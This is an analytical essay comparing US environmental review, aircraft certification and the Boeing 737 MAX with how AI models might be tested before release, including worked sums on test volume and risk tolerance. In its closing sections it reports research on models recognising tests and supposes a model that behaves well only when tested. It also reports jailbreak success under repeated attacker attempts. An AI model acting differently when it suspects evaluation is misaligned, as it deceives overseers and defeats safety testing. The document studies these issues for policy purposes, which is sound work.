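The review of a proposed Utah railway shows what commenters can and can't achieve. In May 2020, a group of Utah counties called the Seven County Infrastructure Coalition asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, to approve about 85 miles of track. The railway would connect the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national network, mainly so that companies could send more crude oil to refineries elsewhere. The Board prepared a full environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025).

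The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups commented on the draft, asking the Board to look harder at the railway's effects elsewhere: more drilling in the basin, more oil trains on existing lines, and more refining on the Gulf Coast, where some communities already lived with heavy pollution. The Board approved the railway without studying the drilling and refining in detail, although it set conditions to reduce environmental harm.

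The objectors sued, and in August 2023 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the statement and the approval. The court reasoned that the Board could reject a railway whose environmental harms outweighed its benefits, so the Board had to consider those harms even if it couldn't control them directly. In May 2025, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling.

The comments did not change the Board's study on the question the objectors cared about most, but they helped the objectors build a lawsuit, and the railway lost its approval for 21 months as a result. A developer might reasonably conclude from this that the main purpose of answering comments is to avoid losing in court.

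### How closely courts check

All eight justices who took part in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* ruled for the railway, but they disagreed about why. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on how broad and deep a study should be. An agency can leave out the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells, even if those projects are foreseeable and wouldn't happen without the one under review.

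Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three, gave a narrower reason. Railways generally have to accept any kind of freight, so in her view the Board couldn't lawfully reject this railway because it would carry oil, and studying the oil's effects could not have changed the decision. This principle is appealing because a study that can't affect any decision is mostly a waste of money. But it makes the right amount of study depend on the decision-maker's legal powers, and the appeals court had understood the Board's powers more broadly.

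Courts had previously asked whether an agency had taken a "hard look" at the effects. Agencies often lost, according to ACUS, and then had to stop the project until they complied. So an objector with a good lawyer could indirectly set the depth of a study, and officials had a reason to study everything a judge might later ask about.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or invented a new one. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* treats the decision as part of a wider weakening of environmental law. The American College of Environmental Lawyers (2025) describes two cases in which appeals courts relied on the decision to reject challenges to gas pipelines. Deference to agencies still has limits, though.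 Mondaq's *How Much Deference to Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County* discusses a later case in which a court threw out a Forest Service plan because the agency had made findings about how protective the plan was without establishing where its temporary roads would go.

### Page limits, deadlines and applicants' own reports

Congress had already tried to shorten reviews in 2023, when it added the page limits and deadlines in the table. The limit of 150 pages for a full statement is less than half the 2019 median of 312 pages reported by the R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, which put the 2016 median at 490. But the limit excludes citations and appendices, so agencies can move material into appendices to meet it.

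An agency can also extend a deadline after consulting the applicant. If it misses the deadline, the applicant can ask a court to set a new one, normally within 90 days. Since July 2025, applicants have also been able to pay 125% of the expected cost for a faster review, with a full statement due within a year or an assessment within 180 days.

The 2023 law also required agencies to let applicants write the documents under supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it. When commenters warned the Interior Department about conflicts of interest, it replied that Congress had settled that question by allowing the practice. The department requires applicants to hand over all the studies and technical reports behind the document and to certify that the material is complete. This safeguard is important because officials can't properly check a summary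 if the company has withheld unfavorable data.

The central regulations are no longer in effect. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Council had no authority to issue binding rules, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council to propose withdrawing the regulations. The withdrawal took effect that April, and the Council confirmed it in January 2026. NEPA remains in force, but each agency now has its own procedures.

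The public's biggest loss is the guaranteed chance to comment on a draft. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that the agencies' new procedures generally make publishing a draft optional. Interior Department officials must ask for comments when they announce a full statement, but can choose whether to ask again later. They have continued to take comments in some reviews. Someone who comments only at the start can ask for a study of flooding but can't point out that the finished study used the wrong river data.

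Companies may want to keep the draft stage anyway. *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), written by the law firm WilmerHale for its clients, advises them to consider public involvement even where it's optional, because it can reveal objections early and make the decision easier to defend in court.

### Whether review causes delay

Critics say that NEPA holds up useful projects for years. The full statements that agencies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, and 41% took two years or less. The median for those finished in 2019 was 3.6 years. Of the 1,903 statements in the Council's data, 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

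In *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, Driggs, Thomas and Granier blame NEPA reviews and lawsuits for a 17-year delay at a gold mine in Alaska. All three have represented mining interests, and they presumably didn't pick a typical mine. Broader data on lawsuits are more persuasive. Among 355 major energy and transport projects whose reviews finished between 2010 and 2018, 28% of those needing a full environmental impact statement faced a lawsuit before construction. For solar projects, the figure was nearly two-thirds. Solar farms can damage desert habitats, but they probably weren't the most environmentally harmful projects on the list.

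The Center for Progressive Reform, which advocates stronger regulation, replies that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. The Council's figures measure how long a review lasted, not how much sooner the project would have started without it, so they can't settle this. A review's recorded length includes time when a company was redesigning its project or Congress was holding up the work. Agencies also took a median of 2.8 months to announce a decision after the final statement, though the rules required only a 30-day wait, so something other than the study delayed them.

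Shorter reviews might also move the delay to the courts. The R Street Institute found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face lawsuits as other agencies. This is weak evidence, since logging decisions would probably attract lawsuits however long the review was, and *Seven County* has made a short statement easier to defend. It is too early to judge the 2023 deadlines. Most of the fall in review times since 2019 came before them, and many statements finished since 2023 began under the old rules. Better data may help. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) uses a new collection of 120,000 documents from all three levels of review.

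NEPA probably causes serious delays for a minority of large projects, and the threat of a lawsuit probably makes other reviews longer than necessary. The evidence that NEPA is the main reason projects take so long in general is much weaker.

A related complaint is that the process favours organised objectors. Anyone can comment, but reading hundreds of pages takes time and suing takes money. Neighbours who would lose their view have a strong reason to make the effort, while a million people who would each save a few dollars on electricity do not. The high rate of lawsuits against solar projects fits this explanation.

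But applicants are usually better organised than anyone else. They can write the first draft, pay for a faster review and go to court over a missed deadline. Organised objectors also sometimes raise the concerns of people who might otherwise be ignored, as when a Colorado county and environmental groups objected to pollution on the Gulf Coast. Scoping is a good way to find facts and harms that officials have missed, but not to find out how much risk the public will accept, because the people who respond, like the patients who testify at FDA hearings, may not be typical.

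### What could transfer to AI testing

Tiers would make sense for AI, since developers release many minor updates as well as new frontier models. A regulator could exempt some kinds of update, require a short assessment when it is unclear whether a model has dangerous abilities, and reserve the deepest testing for models that probably have them. The exemptions would be hard to choose. Agencies know what usually happens after routine maintenance because they have approved it thousands of times, but a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't expect.

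Public scoping could also work for AI. Before testing began, a developer or regulator could ask the public which harms to look for and who might suffer them. Nurses, teachers and bank security staff might think of problems that AI researchers wouldn't. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies focus on a similar, narrow set of risks, and public comment would help broaden it. Some details would have to stay secret, such as the exact tasks in a biological weapons test, but people can comment on which dangers matter without seeing them. The Interior Department's demand for all the underlying studies would be worth copying, since AI developers already run most of their own tests.

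Other parts of NEPA fit AI badly. Its methods work best when effects are local, so that officials can find the people who live near a mine and ask them about it. A frontier model could affect most of the world's people. The line the Supreme Court drew in *Seven County* would be especially bad to copy. The Interior Department's handbook now lets officials leave out effects that a third party would have to initiate. In AI, that could exclude criminals using a model for hacking and terrorists using it to make a weapon, which are among the main reasons for testing.

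The other obstacle is speed. A 2.2-year review would be much too slow for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced six weeks after starting to use it internally. NEPA's programmatic reviews offer a partial solution. An agency studies a group of related actions once and relies on the analysis for up to five years, unless important new information appears. Five years is far too long for AI, but a regulator could consult the public once a year on which harms developers should test for, without delaying individual releases.

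## Aircraft certification: a target set by the regulator, testing done by the maker

Aviation regulators set a strict safety limit for passenger aircraft, unlike US environmental law, which doesn't limit how much harm a project may do. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could fly a new aircraft for long enough to check this, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies mostly on engineering analysis. It lets the manufacturer's employees approve much of that analysis. US aviation has an excellent safety record overall, but the same system approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people.

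### Where one in a billion came from

The number comes from Concorde. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how British regulators derived it in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in an aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up the risk from every possible failure would have been very laborious, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

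(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it. The 100 was a convenient assumption, and the calculation started from how safe aircraft already were, not from how much risk passengers would accept.

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours appears only in guidance. The binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any design in which a single failure could cause one. A design that meets the numerical limit can still fail certification if experience shows that the failure happens.

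The FAA interprets "extremely improbable" to mean that nobody expects the failure during the working life of all aircraft of that type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a failure at the one-in-a-billion limit would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 kinds of failure were at the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophes. Most kinds are presumably much rarer, but the limit is a rate per hour, so it doesn't get stricter when airlines buy more aircraft.

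### More analysis for worse failures

Early in the design, the manufacturer lists what each system does, what would happen if it failed, and how bad that would be. The severity of a failure determines how rare it must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | A brief review of the design and installation |
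| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | A good record for a similar system, or a mostly qualitative analysis |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million | A detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | The same, plus proof that no single failure could cause it |

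Software gets similar treatment. The industry standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor.

Matching the amount of analysis to the severity of a possible failure is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and AI developers could do something similar by testing hardest for the worst harms. But if the manufacturer underestimates the severity of a failure at the start, it will do too little analysis and may never discover the mistake.

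The rules can also be slow to address known problems. Some failures stay hidden, such as a broken backup that nobody notices until the main system fails too. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced a limit on such catastrophic combinations of failures. An advisory working group had recommended consistent rules in May 2010, and Europe adopted them in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA did.

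### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

By the rule of three from drug trials, showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once per billion flight hours takes about 3 billion hours without one. That would take one aircraft flying day and night some 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft 340 years, which is longer than a manufacturer would wait to sell them.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times as strict: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Software that barely met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and one failure would be very weak evidence about the true rate.

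Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The common bugs show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, so a long record of successful tests before it may be weak evidence that the repaired version is reliable.

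Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple formula for what a clean test shows. Suppose that someone starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after such a short test must have been confident before it, and the important question is whether they had good reasons.

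### What certifiers use instead

For hardware, the reasons can be quite good. Engineers know from experience how often a pump or a sensor fails, and they can calculate how often a combination of parts will fail without having to observe those failures. Redundancy makes very low failure rates possible. If each of three computers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

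The calculation holds only if the computers fail independently. A single fire or software bug could make all three fail at once. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes of failure and to separate systems that back each other up.

Having different teams write separate versions of the same software helps less than one might hope. In experiments, the versions tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because an input that is hard for one team is often hard for another. This is a reason to be cautious about using one AI model to check another, especially if the two had similar training.

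Manufacturers can also point to the service history of a similar system. That works well for a pump that has barely changed, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A company's general record isn't enough either. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that it succeeds again is only 11 in 12.

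In response, the aviation industry has certifiers check that developers followed a rigorous process, with more rigour for more dangerous functions, and sets no numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. The FAA's best reply is that aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe in service. That record is strong evidence for the approach as a whole but weaker evidence that any new design is safe.

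### Nuclear safety limits

British nuclear regulators dealt with the software problem by limiting what a company could claim. According to Littlewood and Strigini, under the guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that required more safety than that had to have a separate backup.

Nuclear regulators also set targets for the risk to the public. When the annual risk of death falls between the two UK limits mentioned earlier, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, an operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator and the regulator can argue about what is reasonable within that hundredfold range.

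The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that, for people living near a plant, the risk of dying in a nuclear accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. The Commission held workshops and public meetings and asked for comments on drafts before adopting its goals in 1986. This let the public comment on how much risk was acceptable, a question that environmental review leaves out. The Commission still made the decision, and engineers worked out what it required of a reactor.

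### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Before both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

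Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the reasoning behind this classification. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It had tested this in a simulator, but had not simulated the faulty sensor, which also set off several other cockpit warnings. The NTSB found that the pilots on the two flights hadn't responded as Boeing assumed, and that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

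The classification mattered more than any later calculation. The rules allow a failure classified as major to happen once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single fault. The MAX fleet had probably flown around a million hours by the second crash, so about ten malfunctions would have been within the limit. Three are known: the two crashes, and a flight the day before the first crash whose crew regained control. MCAS may well have been as reliable as Boeing's analysis required. But if Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it couldn't have relied on a single sensor.

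During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reported a government investigation's finding that Boeing hadn't told the FAA about the scope of its changes to MCAS or their possible effects on safety. In Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international team of regulators said it believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a further analysis, which would probably have revealed the danger.

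### What the FAA had delegated

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it appoint employees of the manufacturer to approve work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that by 2016 the employees were responsible for 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered MCAS. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

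An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements didn't give the delegated employees enough independence.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher. It describes a 2013 meeting where Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. The staff decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount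 of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did delegated work for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing also knew of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic. The committee's staff found that Boeing hadn't shared the test result with the FAA.

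The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready.

### What changed afterwards

In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating approval of a critical design feature. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and manufacturers can be fined for pressuring them or withholding safety-critical information. These provisions respond closely to what went wrong with MCAS.

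The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. It took over the final inspection and certification of each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do this again in alternate weeks. In 2024, an expert panel required by the reform law reported that Boeing's new arrangements made retaliation against employees who do delegated work harder but still possible. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rule that determines how far a new version of an old aircraft has to meet current standards.

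Having the regulator run a test isn't a complete solution either. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

### The case for delegation and the case against it

The main argument for delegation is that the manufacturer knows the aircraft best. Its engineers have worked on the design for years and can often spot a problem an outsider would miss. A regulator that did all the work itself would need thousands more specialists and would probably have to hire many of them from the companies it regulates. Delegation also lets the FAA concentrate on the riskiest features. Aviation became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating heavily.

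The main argument against delegating testing to the maker is that the company's knowledge helps the regulator only if the company shares it. People at Boeing knew how much MCAS had changed and how slowly a test pilot had responded. Delegation should have given the FAA access to this kind of information, but the people who had it worked for a company that was trying to avoid delay and extra pilot training. A regulator that delegates can also lose the expertise it needs to recognise a bad analysis or to know which parts of the work it shouldn't delegate.

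I think the MAX is a stronger argument against letting the manufacturer decide on its own how severe a failure would be than against letting it run the tests. Boeing's engineers were the obvious people to operate the simulator. But classifying the failure as "major" determined how much evidence Boeing needed, and a low classification could save Boeing money. A regulator with limited staff should probably check those classifications first, and check them again whenever the design changes.

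This applies even more strongly to AI. The FAA defined "catastrophic" and set the limit before Boeing began, whereas an AI developer often decides for itself which dangers are severe, how hard to look for them and what result is acceptable.

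## A worked example: how much testing for how many users

The 1,500 patients in the drug guideline and the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft stay the same however many people will be exposed. It isn't obvious whether an AI model with more users should get more testing, or how much more. In the invented example below, three reasonable rules give very different answers.

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot to 100 million people, who will each use it ten times a week. That makes 520 sessions per user per year, or 52 billion in total. Suppose also that a tiny fraction of sessions leads to a serious harm, such as bad medical advice that puts someone in hospital. Before release, the company runs test sessions to look for these harms. How many does it have to run without finding any?

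### Capping the total harm

One option is to limit the total number of harms, say to 100 a year. With 52 billion sessions, the rate has to be below about 1.9 in a billion. By the rule of three, the company needs about 1.6 billion test sessions without a failure to be 95% confident of this.

More generally, if *N* is the number of users, *s* is the number of sessions per user per year, and *H* is the number of harms allowed per year, the number of test sessions is

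*n* = 3*sN*/*H*

So the amount of testing grows in proportion to the number of users. In this example, the company runs 15.6 test sessions per user, or 3% of a year's expected use. After release, users would run as many sessions in 11 days as the company ran in the whole test.

A test of 1.6 billion sessions is enormous but physically possible, since a company can run thousands of sessions at once. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. The invented company would need about 1,200 times as many.

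A cap on total harm allows more risk per user when a product has fewer users. If the chatbot had only 1 million users, 100 harms a year would give each user a 1 in 10,000 risk. UK nuclear regulators call that level of risk unacceptable for deaths. The total harm allowed also depends on what counts as one product. Ten companies with 10 million users each could cause 1,000 harms a year between them, while one company with all 100 million users could cause only 100.

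### Capping the risk to each person

Another option is to limit the risk to each user, say to one in a million per year, which is the level that UK nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable for deaths. Dividing by 520 sessions again gives about 1.9 in a billion per session, so the company again needs about 1.6 billion clean test sessions. But if *r* is the yearly risk allowed per person, the formula is now

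*n* = 3*s*/*r*

and the number of users has dropped out. A chatbot with a thousand users needs as much testing as one with a billion.

The two caps require the same amount of testing at 100 million users, because 100 harms among 100 million people is a risk of one in a million per person. With 1 million users, the per-person cap requires 100 times as much testing as the cap on total harm. With a billion users, the per-person cap requires a tenth as much testing and allows 1,000 harms a year.

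The per-person cap makes sense from a user's point of view. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a rash has little reason to care how many other people use it. The benefit also grows with the number of users, so the harm stays in proportion to the benefit. But a hospital system or a government has to deal with all the harms, and 1,000 are worse than 100. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice of a risk criterion can reflect an ethical view, such as one based on overall welfare, fairness or rights, and that people rarely make this explicit.

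The average risk can also understate the risk to heavy users. Someone who uses the chatbot 100 times a week runs ten times the average risk, and keeping that person's risk below one in a million takes about 16 billion test sessions.

### Weighing the cost of tests against the cost of harm

Both caps ignore the cost of testing. A third option is to choose the amount of testing that minimises the combined cost of tests and harm.

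Let *c* be the cost of one test session. After *n* clean sessions, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3/*n*, so a year of use could cause up to 3*sN*/*n* harms. If each harm costs *h*, the possible loss is *kN*/*n*, where *k* = 3*sh*. The total to minimise is

*cn* + *kN*/*n*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *c* = *kN*/*n*², so

*n* = √(*kN*/*c*)

The best amount of testing therefore grows with the square root of the number of users. A hundred times as many users justifies ten times as much testing. Each extra test costs the same but reduces the remaining risk by less than the test before it.

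The table uses assumed costs of 10 cents per test session and $1.56 million per serious harm. With these costs, all three rules give the same result at 100 million users, where the company would spend $156 million on tests.

| Users | Test sessions: total harm capped at 100 a year | Test sessions: risk per person capped at one in a million | Test sessions: lowest combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
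| 1 million | 16 million | 1.6 billion | 160 million |
| 100 million | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1 billion | 16 billion | 1.6 billion | 4.9 billion |

Minimising the combined cost gives a compromise between the two caps. As the number of users grows, the total harm allowed rises but the risk to each person falls, because more people share the cost of making the chatbot safer.

The square root depends on some strong assumptions. The formula uses the highest plausible rate of harm instead of the expected rate, which is roughly a third as high. Using the expected rate would reduce the amount of testing by a factor of about 1.7. The formula also leaves out what users lose when testing delays a release. If each extra test kept a useful product from every user for a little longer, the cost of testing would grow with *N* too, *N* would cancel, and the best amount of testing would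 no longer depend on the number of users. Companies can run tests in parallel, so the best amount probably does grow with *N*, but more slowly than its square root.

The result also depends on whose costs the formula counts. A company that expects to pay, through lawsuits and lost customers, for only 1% of the harm it causes would minimise its own costs by doing a tenth of the testing. This is a fairly strong argument against leaving the decision entirely to the company, even if it calculates correctly.

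### The square root in drug trials

Statisticians have found the same pattern in medicine. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) consider a trial that compares two treatments, after which every remaining patient gets the one that looks better. A larger trial makes the right choice more likely, but it costs more and leaves fewer patients to benefit from the choice. They prove that for large populations, the best trial size grows with the square root of the number of patients. This holds for many kinds of medical outcome and many ways of valuing those outcomes, provided that patients in the trial do no better on average than they would outside it on the better treatment.

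The reason is similar to the one for the chatbot. The error in a trial's estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Doctors are likely to choose the wrong treatment only if the difference between the two is about as small as that error. So the chance of a wrong choice and the harm it does to each patient both shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, and the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

One of their examples is a vaccine against Hib, a bacterial infection, for Navajo children. About 5,400 Navajo children were born each year, so a decision that lasted 20 years would affect 108,000. In the best trial, 3,162 children received the vaccine and 1,585 received a placebo. The approximate formula gave a trial with 866 more children in total, but the expected number of infections over the 20 years differed by only 0.5, so getting the size somewhat wrong matters very little near the optimum.

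In another example, a conventional trial of 111 patients was the right size for a population of about 3,000, and one of 704 patients was the right size for a little over 100,000. For very small populations, it may be best not to run a trial. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* presents a later model in which this was true for fewer than about 3,000 patients, because a trial would cost more than the information was worth.

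Stallard and colleagues acknowledge that trial designers have very rarely used this approach. It can also produce designs that a drug regulator would probably reject. One of the optimal trials had a 39% chance of recommending a treatment that would only just break even. That mistake does patients little harm, so the method allows it, but regulators usually limit false approvals to a few percent.

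### How far risk tolerance moves the answer

The limit of 100 harms a year was arbitrary. If people would accept only 10, the company would need ten times as much testing. For catastrophes, the range of reasonable limits is far wider.

Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, collected numbers from other industries for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The most that regulators and industry bodies would tolerate for events that kill at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 per year to 1 in 10 billion. The level they considered broadly acceptable was generally 100 times lower still. (The survey figures that Koessler and colleagues cite are somewhat stricter, but span nearly as wide a range.)

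Suppose the same chatbot, with its 52 billion sessions a year, must cause such an event less than once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, testers would then need 1.6 quadrillion sessions without such an event, as many as 100 million users would generate in 30,000 years. If the limit were once in 10 billion years, the same users would need 30 billion years, about twice the age of the universe.

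Neither test is possible, but their ratio is informative. Going from 1 million users to a billion changes the amount of testing by a factor of at most 1,000, while going from one end of the range of tolerances to the other changes it by a factor of a million. People who agree about the statistics and the number of users may still disagree about how much testing a model needs, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

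Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively proposed using these tolerances for AI. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy sorted models into levels with increasingly strict safeguards. The researchers suggested that a model should enter the fourth level if its risk without safeguards exceeded the maximum tolerance the company had chosen from the range, and the third level at one hundredth of that maximum. Anthropic's own tentative threshold for the fourth level was much looser, applying when AI added as much risk of misuse in some area as already existed without AI. For biological catastrophes, the researchers put this existing risk at around 1 in 100 per year, 100 times the most lenient figure in the survey.

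They also objected to defining the threshold relative to existing risk at all, because that risk changes over time and a company could pick whichever estimate suited it. Still, Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI organisations now judge a model by the risk it adds to some baseline, and that developers choose different baselines.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends eventually stating the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. Until that is feasible, developers could describe severity through scenarios and attach a probability to each. A drawback of simply multiplying is that a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people counts the same as a 1-in-10 chance of killing one, whereas governments are often stricter about single events with many deaths.

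Precise limits also need precise estimates to compare with them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe tend to span a very broad range, and recommends a margin of safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and companies shouldn't choose the limits themselves, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set acceptable failure rates for AI through public deliberation.

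### Where the sums fail for AI

The rule of three assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of real ones, but most AI tests aren't. Developers write difficult or suspicious questions on purpose, which helps them find failures but doesn't give a good estimate of how often failures will happen in real use.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix this in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers report that the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. But one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real product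 closely enough. For GPT-5.4 overall, the method did no better than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. It was more useful where behaviour had changed a lot.

The method also can't measure rates as low as those in the example. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a session is a single message, the chatbot's limit is about 2,600 times lower than that. OpenAI therefore still relies on experts who search for rare, severe failures.

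Even with enough sessions, a person or an automated checker has to judge them. If an automated checker raises a false alarm once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 1.6 billion sessions produces about 160,000 false alarms for people to sort through. If the checker can't recognize a kind of harm, the test won't reveal it. A conversation may also look harmless even when it leads to real harm, because the harm depends on what the user does next.

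Models may also notice that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own earlier conversations and tasks, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 16 million of the 1.6 billion test sessions would then show how it normally behaves. Replaying real conversations helps a lot, because GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones.

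Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for the calculation, because criminals look for inputs that work, rather than using a model at random, and try again when one fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%, so the two models looked about equally safe on one attempt but differed greatly in how safe they were against a persistent attacker.

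In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) suggest a better starting point for misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. This makes the number of attackers more important than the number of users. But they had to assume many of the inputs for cyberattacks, and they found too little evidence to set a limit for biological attacks.

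Another difference from drugs is that every copy of a model has the same flaws. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on hundreds of thousands of variations of simple maths problems and found that failures clustered on a few inputs. For one model and one type of problem, 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7. A large random test can still estimate the average failure rate correctly, but the failures may not be spread evenly over time. If a news story or a popular new app makes a rare input common, the same mistake could happen in millions of sessions in a day.

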